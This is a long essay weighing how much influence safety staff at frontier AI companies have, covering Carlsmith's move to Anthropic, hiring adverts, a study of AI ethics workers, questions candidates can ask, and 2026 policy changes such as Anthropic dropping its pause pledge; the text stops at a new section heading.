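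He also said the answer did not have to settle his own decision. He reasoned that a new employee by default adds to whatever the institution is already doing, so someone who joins a harmful company will probably do harm. But a particular person's work can do enough good to outweigh this. He gave the example of Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez, who work on AI safety at Anthropic, and said he also knew people doing good at institutions he considered much more harmful. He acknowledged that taking such a job might be morally wrong even if its consequences were good. He had a fairly strong intuition that it was right for at least some of these people, but did not try to prove it.

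The distinction between a company's effect and an employee's effect is sound, and Conor Barnes relied on it in 2024 when he defended OpenAI job listings. But each applicant still has to judge whether they are an exception, and most want the job, which could bias their judgment. Carlsmith's intuition about researchers he knows is also weak evidence about other applicants.

Greg Colbourn, a commenter, wrote that Carlsmith's essay read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic, yet reached the opposite conclusion. He thought Carlsmith had overlooked opposing the company, for instance by lobbying for an international treaty to restrain all AI companies. The philosopher Richard Chappell replied that Carlsmith simply disagreed with Colbourn about how strong the objections were, and was inclined to side with Carlsmith. Colbourn was right that the comparison should include the best alternative.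 Carlsmith had said that much of his uncertainty was about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere, but he chose not to explain his thinking on this, so readers can check most of his reasoning but not the comparison that may matter most. Another commenter, calebp, thought that many people who could join Anthropic could do something more ambitious, but that observers lack much of the information needed to make that choice.

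### Restraining AI, and too much talent in one place

Some people think the priority should be to slow or halt frontier AI development, ideally through a properly enforced global agreement. Carlsmith calls this capability restraint. He supports it, and thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would not currently let any company try to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. The objection to his job is that people can pursue restraint better from outside, because frontier AI companies have strong incentives to resist it.

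He replied that restraint mostly gives people more time, and that somebody has to use that time to learn how to make powerful AI safe. He did not want to rely entirely on a very long global pause. He also thought insiders could help bring about restraint, because a company can develop ways to measure danger, share credible evidence of it and support regulation.

That is a good answer to people who think all safety work should aim at a pause, but a less convincing reason to join a company to promote one. Carlsmith thought it plausible that he would push harder for regulation than Anthropic did, but he was hired to work on Claude's character and said that restraint was not his current focus. A hire who tests models for dangerous abilities could contribute more directly, provided the company publishes the results.

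Anthropic may also have too many safety-minded people already. Carlsmith listed possible consequences, including groupthink, reluctance in the wider field to criticise the company, and a shortage of talent in places where it would be more useful. He called this a real concern and a reason for others to think hard about where to work. He accepted these downsides in his own case because he thought the work he wanted to do was notably better at Anthropic, and he saw some benefit in having like-minded colleagues.

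Holden Karnofsky defended this concentration in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025. He suggested that eight or nine of every ten talented people focused on safety should go to the most responsible company they can think of, and one or two to the others. He thought people did better work among colleagues who shared their aims. He also thought responsible companies should have an advantage in recruiting, because other companies would have less reason to become more responsible if most of the best candidates went to the worst ones.

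Karnofsky has a conflict of interest, since he works at Anthropic and is married to its president. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, put the family's stake at tens and conceivably hundreds of millions of dollars. Karnofsky said the concern about bias was legitimate and that he did not expect people to trust him. He also said not everyone who wants to work on AI safety should join Anthropic, and that other organisations were doing amazing work.

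He also argued that replaceability counts against joining a worrying company. Such companies usually want at least some safety work, he said, so they move people over from capabilities when safety staff leave. Someone who fills a safety post there may therefore free a colleague to return to making AI more powerful. His impression was that people who had joined the company that seemed to need them more had often left disappointed. The OpenAI departures of 2024 fit this impression, but he offered no figures. The same kind of replacement could also happen at Anthropic.

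### The costs of working inside

Carlsmith is a prolific public writer, so limits on what he could say were a major concern, and he negotiated terms before joining. Anthropic must approve anything he publishes about his work there, but he can write freely on other subjects, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He keeps Anthropic's communications staff informally updated about his plans for writing on AI. He recognised that social pressure, confidential information and lack of time could still restrict him, and said that no longer being able to write what he wanted would be a strong reason to leave.

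These terms are generous, but Anthropic's approval covers the subject Carlsmith will soon know most about. Outsiders will learn his general views on AI more easily than the details of any disagreement he has with a manager about Claude. A junior applicant may also find such terms harder to negotiate. Carlsmith thought it was bad that Anthropic had once used secret non-disparagement agreements, which it has since stopped using and enforcing.

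Working at an AI company may also change what a person believes. Carlsmith said he was lucky to have published many of his main views before joining, and he planned to stay in touch with people who held a variety of opinions. He refused to promise that he would never move closer to his colleagues' views, because they might be right. That is reasonable, but if his views do shift, neither he nor anyone else can easily tell whether he has learned something or conformed. Others can at least compare his later views with his earlier writing. Most applicants have no such record, though before starting they could write down what would make them leave.

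A commenter posted an AI-generated review of the essay that made a related criticism, that Carlsmith had paid too little attention to how safety researchers might all rationalise joining companies they considered dangerous. When several people give similar reasons for accepting well-paid jobs, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had nothing to gain.

Money is a separate source of bias. Many employees hold equity, so a decision that puts safety ahead of commercial success can make them poorer. Carlsmith pointed out that this conflict is more direct for someone who helps make safety decisions than for an ordinary investor in AI, because the employee can affect the value of their own shares. He planned to keep his finances arranged so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its equity lose its value.

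Readers pressed him on why he would accept equity at all. He replied that he cared about how much he could donate, but also about his and his family's security, and that he would accept it for now but keep the option of giving it up later. He also discussed whether companies should pay safety staff entirely in cash, with total pay equal to their colleagues'. This would remove much of the conflict of interest without discouraging applicants, whereas expecting safety staff to take a large pay cut might push strong researchers towards capabilities work. A cash salary can still make people reluctant to annoy their employer, though. An Anthropic employee in the discussion thought equity affected his judgement very little compared with his social environment and the status of his job. Another participant replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences their choices.

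Finally, a respected person who joins a company may lead others to trust it too much. Carlsmith wrote his essay partly to limit this effect. He said he felt better about Anthropic than about some of its competitors, but did not endorse everything it did and would not feel obliged to defend it. He put the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and thought no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence.

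Few employees publish anything so critical of a company they are about to join, and those who read the essay will know where he stands. But many more people may learn that a well-known critic of AI risk has joined Anthropic than will read his long essay on how little that implies, so the essay only partly offsets the endorsement he gives the company by joining.

### How insiders get measures adopted

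Karnofsky's interview explains more clearly what an employee can change. He prefers to find a measure that reduces risk, work on it inside a company until it becomes cheap and practical, and then encourage competitors to copy it. He said an idea might break in a hundred ways when someone first tried it. Employees could find and fix those problems, after which persuading management might take only "a little bit of whining".

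Karnofsky compared this with farm animal campaigns that Open Philanthropy had funded. Activists asked food companies to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs, and many agreed quickly because the change was cheap and protests were bad publicity. He estimated that about half the pledges, maybe more, had been kept. The campaigns aimed to improve the animals' situation, even though it remained bad. He thought AI companies might be harder to embarrass, but that safety staff could similarly work out what standard to ask for.

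80,000 Hours' interview includes two cases from Anthropic. After the company adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, the security team said it needed more people to meet the new requirements, and it got them. The policy also led Anthropic to give priority and resources to Constitutional Classifiers, a safeguard that makes it much harder for users to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. Karnofsky doubted that a fast-moving company with so many priorities would otherwise have done everything needed to guard against the use of AI for biological or chemical weapons.

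The security case is good but limited evidence. Staff asked for something scarce, and management provided it. OpenAI's Superalignment team had also asked for scarce resources that the company had publicly promised, but managers refused. One difference is that Anthropic's policy set out specific requirements, so the security team could show which ones it would miss. However, the account comes from the company and from an employee with a large stake in it. A growing AI company would probably have hired more security staff eventually, so the policy may have sped up the hiring more than it increased it.

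Neel Nanda's advice on persuasion within a larger company is to think of it as a collection of decision-makers rather than a single mind, according to *Neel Nanda on Leading a Google DeepMind Team at 26 (Part 2)*, a set of notes on his September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. Safety staff can gather evidence for a senior person who already supports a measure, and can win over other teams by stressing benefits unrelated to safety. An employee without much authority can therefore contribute to a decision, though the senior supporter deserves some of the credit.

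Nanda's own career shows how an ordinary hire can become a lead. He told 80,000 Hours that he joined Google DeepMind expecting to work as an individual researcher, but a few months later the head of his team decided to step down and he took over. In the earlier illustration, that promotion would multiply a person's influence by ten. But such a promotion is hard to plan for, and Wiblin quotes Nanda as attributing his success mostly to luck.

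Nanda's colleague Rohin Shah thinks that Google DeepMind now has a greater need for people who can put safety measures into practice. Wiblin reports that the main difficulty for Shah's team used to be working out the ideal approach, but is now getting obviously useful measures adopted in a complicated organisation. This supports hiring people who are good at getting things done inside a company. But Shah also named Redwood Research's work as some of the most useful from outside, so a person can supply ideas to Google DeepMind without working there.

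All this agrees with the argument in *Ten people on the inside* that a few staff may get a company to adopt cheap precautions even if it won't pay for expensive ones.

### Whether cheap measures are enough

Karnofsky is much less hopeful about decisions that require sacrifices from the company. He thought it would be wrong for Anthropic to pause while its competitors carried on, because it would lose its position at the frontier without reducing the risk much. But if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he said, he personally would want no part in building it. In less clear cases, he would ask whether a pause might persuade governments or other companies to act.

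He was working on revisions to the Responsible Scaling Policy at the time, and he wanted the next version to drop commitments to pause unilaterally. Anthropic dropped them in February 2026. This might be a case of influence by someone who cares about safety, although the change gave the company more freedom. Management had commercial reasons to want the same change, so it may not have needed much persuading.

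Critics who oppose taking any job at a frontier AI company doubt that cheap measures address the main danger. They argue that these companies put far more effort into making AI powerful than into making it safe, and that one more safety researcher is unlikely to improve the odds much. Anyone hoping to slow a company down would have to reach a senior position, keep their own views, push against the company's financial interests and survive the backlash. If each step had an independent one-in-three chance of success, the chance of managing all four would be 1 in 81.

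These critics are also sceptical about joining in order to raise the alarm. Companies can restrict the most sensitive information to senior staff, and a whistleblower usually gets only one chance. An employee who waits for evidence that will convince outsiders may wait too long. On gaining experience, they argue that anyone skilled enough to get a research job at one of these companies can already do good work elsewhere, for example in policy or at an independent research group.

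The critics have a strong point about measures that spread because they are commercially useful. Many companies adopted reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It made chatbots easier to control, but also much easier to sell. Karnofsky acknowledged that people disagree about whether such methods count as safety work. The more profitable a measure is, the more likely companies are to adopt it without pressure from safety staff, so employees may deserve the least credit for the easiest successes.

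Wiblin also raised the concern that several careful companies might adopt good measures and still fail to prevent a disaster if the most reckless company had the best model, or if a terrorist could choose whichever model had the weakest safeguards. Karnofsky agreed that safety at Anthropic alone would achieve little. But if most of the leading companies copied a measure, he expected the safer AI systems, with most of the world's resources behind them, to help contain the dangerous ones. He thought this more likely than not to work, and compared it to police usually maintaining order despite having more constraints than criminals. The comparison is weaker for biological weapons, because a small group might do enormous damage with them, and both men recognised this as a possible exception.

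The disagreement over these jobs therefore depends heavily on how much danger the cheap measures remove. The table below uses invented figures, in percentage points of catastrophic risk, to show how far apart two people's conclusions can be when they disagree only about this. Both think that a hire raises the chance of a cheap measure by 2 percentage points and the chance of a major delay by 0.02 percentage points. They also agree that the delay would remove 5 points of risk and that the hire adds 0.002 points of risk by helping the company.

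| Effect of one hire on the risk | Defender | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Risk a cheap measure would remove | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Expected reduction through cheap measures | 0.01 | 0.0004 |
| Expected reduction through a major delay | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Added by helping the company | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Net reduction | 0.009 | −0.0006 |

The defender and the critic agree that a new hire can do little to delay a model, but the defender concludes that the job does good and the critic that it does harm. Evidence that Anthropic expanded its security team should reassure the defender, but it won't persuade a critic who thinks the main danger is an AI that nobody knows how to control. To change the critic's mind, the defender would have to show either that measures requiring little sacrifice from the company work against that danger, or that insiders can bring about a decision that requires a large sacrifice.

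Carlsmith thought that Anthropic might one day need to drop out of the race on its own, and wished he were more confident that it would. A commenter, Michael Dickens, asked what conditions would justify this, since the essay did not specify any. Michaël Trazzi asked whether investors would respond by replacing Dario Amodei, the chief executive, with someone who would maximise profits. As Trazzi understood it, investors could not dismiss Amodei directly, because a trust set up to represent the public interest controlled three of the five board seats. But he thought a large enough majority of voting shareholders might be able to change the trust's powers first. Safety staff who wanted Anthropic to stop might therefore need support from its shareholders as well as its chief executive.

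## 2024 to 2026: how hiring pitches overstate influence

Carlsmith explained at length what he would not be able to change through his job at Anthropic. Most applicants don't get such a candid account. They learn about a safety job from an advert, interviews and conversations with current employees, and they can come away expecting far more influence than they would have, even if nobody has lied to them.

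### How the impression grows

Recruiters can describe what a team achieves and leave applicants to assume that they would each have that much influence. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, told potential recruits to Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team that, without the team, plausibly nobody would have done much of its research. This may well be true, and it is a good reason for Google to have the team, but an applicant needs to know what the team would fail to do with one person fewer. In the earlier illustration, confusing the team's influence with one person's overstated an ordinary hire's influence twentyfold.

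Rohin Shah, who leads the team, told Wiblin that company safety teams are probably the biggest force in making AI systems technically safe. He also said in that interview that a change to Gemini, Google's main AI model, can upset so many other things that the company can make only a few safety changes at a time. Suppose 20 people get four changes into Gemini each year, an average of one for every five people. If Gemini can't absorb a fifth change, a twenty-first person's good idea adds nothing unless it replaces a worse one. But an engineer who can get changes in faster may add more than the average member. Two people joining the same team could therefore add very different amounts of influence.

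Access to senior people can sound like authority. Anthropic's 2024 advert *Generalist, Responsible Scaling Team* offered work on a team that would "help leadership align" on how to develop AI responsibly and make "object level decisions as needed" while putting Anthropic's commitments into practice. Helping leaders agree is a form of advice, while the second task sounds more like authority to decide. But Anthropic was describing the whole team, so a new generalist could not tell which decisions would be theirs. By January 2026, Anthropic described a similar job more modestly, as helping to carry out and improve its Responsible Scaling Policy.

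Anthropic has been more specific about a programme manager for the same policy. It wants this person to gather the safety reviews before each launch, point out gaps early enough for someone to act on them, and represent the programme in meetings about whether a model is ready. This person should hear about launches in time to object, which many employees can't count on. But none of these duties includes the power to stop a launch, and the board must approve updates to the policy. Anthropic also advertises a research job with experiments that "feed into" the design of the policy, but the results could do that without changing the policy.

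Employers can also stretch the meaning of "safety" or "alignment". Raemon pointed out that OpenAI used "alignment" for many other kinds of work and eventually coined "superalignment" for work closer to the original meaning. The stated goal of OpenAI's *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* job is to build "safer, more capable base models" and to test them for unsafe behaviour earlier in training. The testing is safety work, but applicants can't tell from the stated goal what the team does when safety and capability conflict. OpenAI listed another job, *Safety Transparency Editor, Safety Systems*, under marketing. The editor explains the company's technical safety work to outsiders, which could help them hold OpenAI to account, but applicants can't tell much from the word "safety" in the title about the editor's influence over what OpenAI builds.

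None of these jobs is necessarily safety-washing, which means presenting ordinary or token work as safety work to gain trust or recruits. To prove safety-washing, an outsider would need to know what the company intended. Raemon worried about the effect on recruits as well as on the public. He thought people in such jobs would get a distorted view of AI safety and become worse researchers than they would have elsewhere.

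Recruiters have good reason to talk about the requests that succeeded. A team that gets three of the twelve things it asks for has a success rate of a quarter, but it can describe all three in an interview, and an applicant who hears of no refusals may assume there were few. OpenAI told applicants in a December 2025 advert, *Head of Preparedness*, that it had "invested deeply" in preparing for dangerous abilities over several generations of models. It did not mention that it had moved the previous head, Aleksander Madry, to a job on AI reasoning in 2024. Fortune (2025) reported the move and added that safety remained a related part of Madry's work.

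Madry's move also shows that a company can change even a very senior safety job after filling it. 80,000 Hours has also heard of companies suggesting that applicants for roles aimed at reducing catastrophic risks try out for other roles instead. It doesn't name the companies or say how often this happens, so the warning is hearsay, though it comes from an organisation that talks to many applicants. It advises people who take these jobs to notice if their role changes and no longer has the effect they wanted.

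### Three adverts, line by line

The table lists what two companies offered in three adverts. The details of the 2024 advert come from text Raemon quoted in the dispute over the 80,000 Hours job board.

| Job | Say over decisions | Resources | Reporting line |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI alignment researcher, 2024 | Helps to plan and prioritise experiments | None named | A small team, with no manager named |
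| OpenAI head of preparedness, 2025 | Ensures that test results "directly inform" launches; refines the framework | A small team, with no stated budget or compute | Part of Safety Systems, with no superior named |
| Google DeepMind safety team, 2026 | Team's work informs how Google sets safety norms and policy | Frontier models and "substantial" compute, with no amount | A team led by Shah |

OpenAI claimed no influence over company decisions for the alignment researcher. It listed six duties:

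- writing code for training models
- running and analysing experiments
- writing other code, such as interfaces for people who work with the models
- collaborating closely with a small team
- understanding the research roadmap, to help plan and prioritise experiments
- designing new ways to use language models in alignment research

Only the last of the six duties in OpenAI's advert mentions alignment, and the other five would fit almost any research job at the company. The researcher gets some say, but only over which experiment comes next. OpenAI wanted people who hoped to push the frontiers of what language models can do, and also people who hoped to keep powerful AI under human control. Raemon had good reason to ask how useful the work was, but the advert did not suggest that the researcher would have a say over launches.

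OpenAI describes its head of preparedness role in much grander terms. This person will "own" the preparedness strategy, lead the development of tests for dangerous abilities, oversee the design of safeguards and refine the Preparedness Framework. For launches, however, OpenAI says only that the head must ensure that test results inform the decision, which depends on whether the decision-makers listen. Under the 2023 draft framework, the decision-makers were OpenAI's leaders. Refining the framework may be the most influential duty, but OpenAI doesn't say who has to approve a change.

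OpenAI also wants someone who can deliver high-quality work "on tight timelines". Shah told 80,000 Hours that companies try to keep their launch schedules as short as possible, which creates pressure to make safety tests quick. His team can push for more time, but only up to a point. A head of preparedness would presumably face similar pressure, so an applicant could ask what happens when a test isn't finished by launch day.

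Other people's descriptions made the job sound even larger. Fortune reported that Altman invited applications from people who wanted to "help the world figure out" how to give advanced tools to cybersecurity defenders but not attackers. He also mentioned gaining confidence in the safety of systems that can improve themselves. These are goals for a whole field, and one person with a small team can contribute only a little to them. SiliconANGLE's (2025) summary of the listing on OpenAI's careers site included setting risk thresholds among the responsibilities. That phrase does not appear in the copy on an investor's job board, though the text there may have been edited. Someone who sets the thresholds has considerably more power than someone who refines a framework that others approve.

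Pay is also a poor guide to influence. OpenAI offered its head of preparedness $555,000 a year plus equity, and OpenAI's *Researcher, Preparedness* (2026) lists $310,000 to $460,000 plus equity for an ordinary researcher. The head's salary is 1.2 to 1.8 times the researcher's, whereas in the earlier illustration a team lead had ten times the influence of an ordinary hire. A very large salary probably reflects the scarcity of the applicant's technical skills more than management's willingness to listen.

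Farquhar and Shah claim more influence for Google DeepMind's safety team than OpenAI did for its alignment researcher, but are franker about the team's limits. They write that the team has significant support from leadership and that its work sets the bar for safety "higher than it would otherwise be". This is the right kind of claim, because it compares what Google does with what it would do without the team, but the advert gives no example of a decision the team changed. They also say that Google's actions tend to affect policy more than the same actions by other companies. If so, influence over Google matters more, but it isn't any easier to get.

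Farquhar and Shah promise that any team member can raise an objection and "will be listened to". They are describing the team's culture, but a hurried applicant could think they are promising that Google's executives will listen. They also say that the team prefers knowledge to advocacy and sees its role mainly as producing evidence and developing techniques. Someone who wants to spend their time arguing for slower launches can tell from this that they would probably be happier elsewhere.

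They also admit that focusing on future systems has probably made the team late to some useful work on present ones. Personnel psychologists call a job description that includes the drawbacks a realistic job preview. It is meant to give applicants accurate expectations, so that people who would dislike the job can drop out before they start. Of the three adverts, Google DeepMind's comes closest to one.

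Neither company promises any of these hires the authority to block a launch. The written adverts are mostly accurate, though their language is sometimes grand. Much of the exaggeration probably comes from how applicants read the adverts and what people tell applicants in conversation. There is no public record of those conversations, so nobody can say how often recruiters promise more than the adverts state.

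### Why nobody corrects it

Raemon suggested that an accurate listing would state that OpenAI had failed to keep its safety promises and that people had left because they felt ineffective. He conceded that this would be a very strange job advert. Employers don't publish such warnings, and the other people an applicant is likely to consult may have their own reasons not to give them.

| Possible reason | What is documented | What is inferred |
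|---|---|---|
| Companies compete for talent | High pay for safety staff | Competition leads recruiters to exaggerate influence |
| Current staff believe in the company | A warning from 80,000 Hours | How much this colours what they tell applicants |
| Advisers want to place people | Nothing about how anyone judges advisers | Advisers make jobs sound better than they are |
| Candidates want a moral reason for a well-paid job | A warning that incentives can cloud judgement | Candidates accept claims about influence too easily |

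Of these warnings, the one about current staff is the most useful to an applicant. 80,000 Hours says that managers and other employees will be excited to describe the good their work does, and that most will be honest. But they are "selected for their belief in the company's decisions", so an applicant who accepts their account without question will probably get a biased picture. 80,000 Hours cites no study for this, but the reasoning is sound, because people who distrust a company are less likely to join it and more likely to leave. 80,000 Hours advises applicants to give more weight to costly actions, such as large expenditures and corporate deals, than to statements by the company or its staff.

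Selection can also reduce overstatement. Farquhar and Shah look for people who believe that AGI might come soon and could threaten humanity's existence. Staff chosen partly for that belief may be more critical of Google than the average employee, and more willing to tell applicants where the company falls short.

Interviews with staff could correct some of the exaggeration, but Rebecca, a commenter on Raemon's post, claimed that 80,000 Hours sends podcast guests its questions in advance and lets them remove answers they regret. She thought this made it easy for a company's public relations team to influence what listeners hear. If she is right, applicants have reason to be cautious about favourable accounts on the podcast. But Shah said on the same podcast that his team has no veto, so guests sometimes reveal limits to their influence.

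The suspicion about advisers has the least support. An organisation that reports how many people it has helped into good jobs has some incentive to recommend jobs that are easy to describe as good, and a funder might reward it for doing so. This is a reasonable guess, but there is no evidence that these incentives have changed anyone's advice about safety jobs. In its published advice, 80,000 Hours tells readers not to join mainly for influence and warns them about their future colleagues, which counts against the suspicion.

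Candidates may be the people least motivated to correct an exaggeration. 80,000 Hours lists high pay and prestige among the advantages of these jobs, and warns that financial and social incentives can make it harder to think objectively about risks. Someone who thinks a company is dangerous but has a $400,000 offer from it has an obvious motive to believe they can change it from inside. After joining, they would have to admit to themselves that they were wrong before they could warn the next applicant. This account of their motives is speculative, but it assumes only ordinary wishful thinking.

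### What happened to ethics staff

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) studied a similar group of employees more closely in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewing people whose job was to get technology companies to build AI responsibly. They contacted more than 150 professionals and completed 25 interviews, each lasting 30 to 70 minutes. Most interviewees were current or former ethics workers, and four worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics. The companies employed between about 6,000 and several hundred thousand people. The researchers also spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars in 2022.

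The ethics staff mostly found their colleagues friendly. One participant, whom the researchers call Kate, said everyone was happy to help. But friendliness did not give staff the authority to require changes before a launch, or the time and money to make them. A former engineer called Morgan said sometimes no vice president would support the ethics team when it got in the way of a product. Staff therefore relied on persuasion, personal relationships and allies in middle management, and whether a company dealt with a problem depended heavily on who happened to be involved.

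Ali and colleagues found three main obstacles to ethics work. Product managers controlled the schedule and resisted recommendations that might delay a launch. Companies rewarded work that improved measures such as revenue or monthly users, while the benefits of ethics work were hard to quantify. An intern called James had to look for proof that slowing users down would save the company more money than it cost, and he never saw anyone produce it. Reorganisations also broke up the relationships that staff depended on, and James had three bosses in three months.

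Some staff succeeded by changing how they described their work. Kate rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and offered to help them make a better product. This tactic makes product work and safety work harder to tell apart. An employee who sincerely cares about preventing harm may still have to present the work as product improvement to get it done, and an outsider who sees only that description could mistake useful work for safety-washing.

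Persuasion also put staff at risk. A participant called Dave left a company where he had started the AI ethics work because he expected to be the one who had to blow the whistle, without protection, if a problem emerged around a launch. He said that people in his position were often not senior enough to make such decisions. Without authority or protection, responsibility for raising the alarm can mostly mean taking the blame, though an applicant might see it as influence.

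The study is good evidence of how these jobs can go wrong, but it can't show how often they do. At most one in six of the people contacted gave an interview. Some refused because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice, and it is unclear whether they had more or less influence than those who took part. The researchers did not check participants' accounts against company decisions. They also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company, but six people from the researchers' own networks are far too few to generalise from.

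Ali and colleagues also cite a 2022 survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that were not implemented. The 80% is a share of auditors, not of recommendations, so an auditor who saw 49 of 50 recommendations adopted would still count towards it. The figure shows that refusals are a normal part of such work, so an applicant should be surprised to hear of none.

Safety staff at frontier AI companies may do better than these ethics staff. Their companies' leaders have said publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe, and safety frameworks require tests that product managers can't simply skip. A small minority of Ali and colleagues' participants worked under a similar rule, a mandatory assessment early in development that could send a sensitive product to a committee for approval, and they mostly liked it. Others had good experiences when teams consulted them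 during a product's design, before a launch date made changes harder. So it is worth asking whether a company's rules bring the safety team in early, or whether the team joins late and only when invited.

### What a candidate can ask

OpenAI's promise that test results will "directly inform launch decisions" could describe a job with great influence or almost none. A candidate can learn more by asking four questions. The answers below are invented, and each weak answer could be true.

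| Question | Weak answer | Strong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who can block a launch over safety? | Leadership takes our advice very seriously. | The chief executive decides. Our manager can recommend against a launch, and has done so twice this year. |
| When did a safety objection last prevail? | We push back all the time. | In March we delayed a model by three weeks to repeat a test. The product team wanted to launch. We lost a similar argument in May. |
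| What compute is guaranteed? | You'll have access to enormous resources. | We have a fixed amount each quarter. Last quarter we asked for more and got about half of it. |
| Who can reassign this role? | You'll be able to shape the role yourself. | The head of research can. Two of our nine people moved to product work last year, one of them unwillingly. |

The strong answers include names or positions, dates, amounts and at least one argument the team lost. A candidate can check them with someone else on the team or, better, with someone who has left. Strong answers can also be discouraging. A candidate who learns that the team loses most of its arguments can still take the job for its direct safety work or career capital, without counting on influence they won't have.

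When 80,000 Hours asked Shah about blocking launches, he said that his team's role is advisory and that if Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, disagrees with a recommendation, Pichai's decision is what matters. If Shah thinks something is wrong, he takes it to his manager, Anca Dragan, who helps lead the later stages of Gemini's training. If she agrees, she takes it a step higher and recommends against the launch. This is a strong answer because a candidate can learn from it who decides, who advises and how many people someone with an objection has to convince along the way.

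Shah also disliked the question because he thought it assumed that safety staff and the company were adversaries. He sees his job as giving decision-makers the information they need to decide well. That may be a healthier way to run a company, and colleagues may stop sharing information with people who constantly try to veto decisions. But if staff have influence only through good information, it matters more to a candidate whether that information has ever changed a launch. Shah explained how staff can raise an objection but gave no example of one that succeeded.

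A candidate should also ask how many objections the team made in the same period, because one success in twenty is weaker evidence of influence than one in two. They should also ask whether the company would have delayed the launch anyway. The answers can reveal problems that Barnes's tests for delisting a team would miss.

OpenAI's broken promise to its Superalignment team showed that a percentage of compute means little unless people have agreed how to calculate it. A candidate can ask how much compute the team has this quarter, who approves requests for more, and what share of those requests that person granted last year. A record of getting enough compute is more reassuring than a large promise. A team may also have little need for a guarantee. Google DeepMind's safety team reported in early 2025 that none of its projects was short of compute and that it needed people far more.

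Companies will sometimes have good reasons not to answer, such as when the case involves an unreleased model or a private argument between executives. Interviewers can usually still describe a case without naming the product, or put the candidate in touch with a former member of the team. A junior applicant may feel unable to press for this before getting an offer, but has more bargaining power afterwards. That is also the time to ask for any promise about the role in writing, including who would have to agree before the company could move them to another team.

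## 2026: did safety staff change company decisions?

A job candidate who asks when a safety objection last prevailed may get a vague answer, but outsiders can ask the same question about several public decisions from 2026. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and in the summer it halted some of its testing and training. OpenAI paused training in August and cancelled the release of a new model in September.

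How much each case shows about safety staff's influence depends on whether they only supplied a test result, or also recommended the decision or had the power to impose it. A test result alone can stop a launch if management already wants to avoid the kind of problem staff found. But then someone else has set the standard, and another employee could often have run the same test. A recommendation is better evidence of influence if management had been inclined to do something else.

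### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February. In the original policy, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0 drops that requirement. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it grades itself on but does not treat as binding, and a report every three to six months on the risks from its models. It also lists what the whole industry would need to do to manage the risks, without promising to do all of it alone.

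Anthropic (2026) said it made the change because its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, American politics had turned against regulation, and some of the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible without help from governments and other companies. For example, the research organisation RAND had concluded that nobody can currently protect a model's weights against the most capable state hackers.

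Much of the pressure for the change came from Holden Karnofsky, whose job was to reduce risk. He had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, before he joined Anthropic to work on this one. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he wrote that he took significant responsibility for the change. He had started pushing for it in February 2025 and had led the drafting. He could recommend the new version but not impose it, because the board has to approve updates to the policy.

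Karnofsky mainly argued that the old policy would soon have required a level of security Anthropic couldn't achieve. The company's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. Anthropic would then have needed to protect its models from state-backed hackers, and he saw no plausible way to do that in time without pausing development, perhaps for years. He expected some competitors to treat such a pause as an opportunity. He also thought the evidence of danger would be too ambiguous to persuade governments, so Anthropic would seem to be raising a false alarm.

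He also worried about the effect on safety staff. Everyone knew that declaring a model too dangerous could do great damage to the company, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models were below the thresholds. He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls. But if he is right about the pressure, a rule that stops a company when its model fails a test can make the test less reliable, because so many people then need the model to pass.

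Karnofsky still credited the old policy with the safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that he had described to 80,000 Hours. He said the work involved many departments, which had other priorities and disagreed about what was dangerous, and the policy made it clear to all of them that the company's leaders wanted it done. When someone proposed weakening a safeguard, colleagues would point out that Anthropic would have to explain the change in its next public report. He thinks the policy worked mostly through this kind of friction, and very little through the threat of a pause. He expects the roadmap to work the same way, through embarrassment, annoyed leaders and performance reviews, though he says this is an open question.

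Karnofsky thinks company safety policies work mainly because some employees take them seriously. If he is right, individual safety staff may matter more under the looser policy, because with fewer fixed rules, more depends on whether those employees speak up and whether anyone listens.

Competition is the obvious alternative explanation for the rewrite. The Wall Street Journal attributed it to competitive pressure, an explanation that Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought left a lot out but was not wrong. Management had good commercial reasons to give up a promise that might have stopped it from training new models. Karnofsky cited the year of effort the rewrite took as evidence that Anthropic could not revise its policy whenever it liked. The delay suggests that somebody resisted or needed convincing, but he did not say who. If other safety staff resisted, they lost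 to a colleague who wanted what suited the company commercially.

Critics saw the change as a broken promise. One commenter on Karnofsky's post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another said people had made career decisions based on it. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in such claims, but was surprised by how few specific examples he had seen. He also noted that the policy had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if its competitors did not make similar ones.

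Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic safety researcher whom Carlsmith had cited as someone doing good there, argued in the same discussion that the old policy had stated clearly when the company would pause. He said its value had always depended on governments turning such policies into law, and that this was now extremely unlikely. A critic replied that Anthropic would pause only if its leaders thought a pause was a good idea, because otherwise they would change the policy. The critic was right as far as employees were concerned, because safety staff could quote the pledge in an argument but could not hold the company to it once the leadership and the board wanted it changed.

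### OpenAI pauses training after the Hugging Face attack

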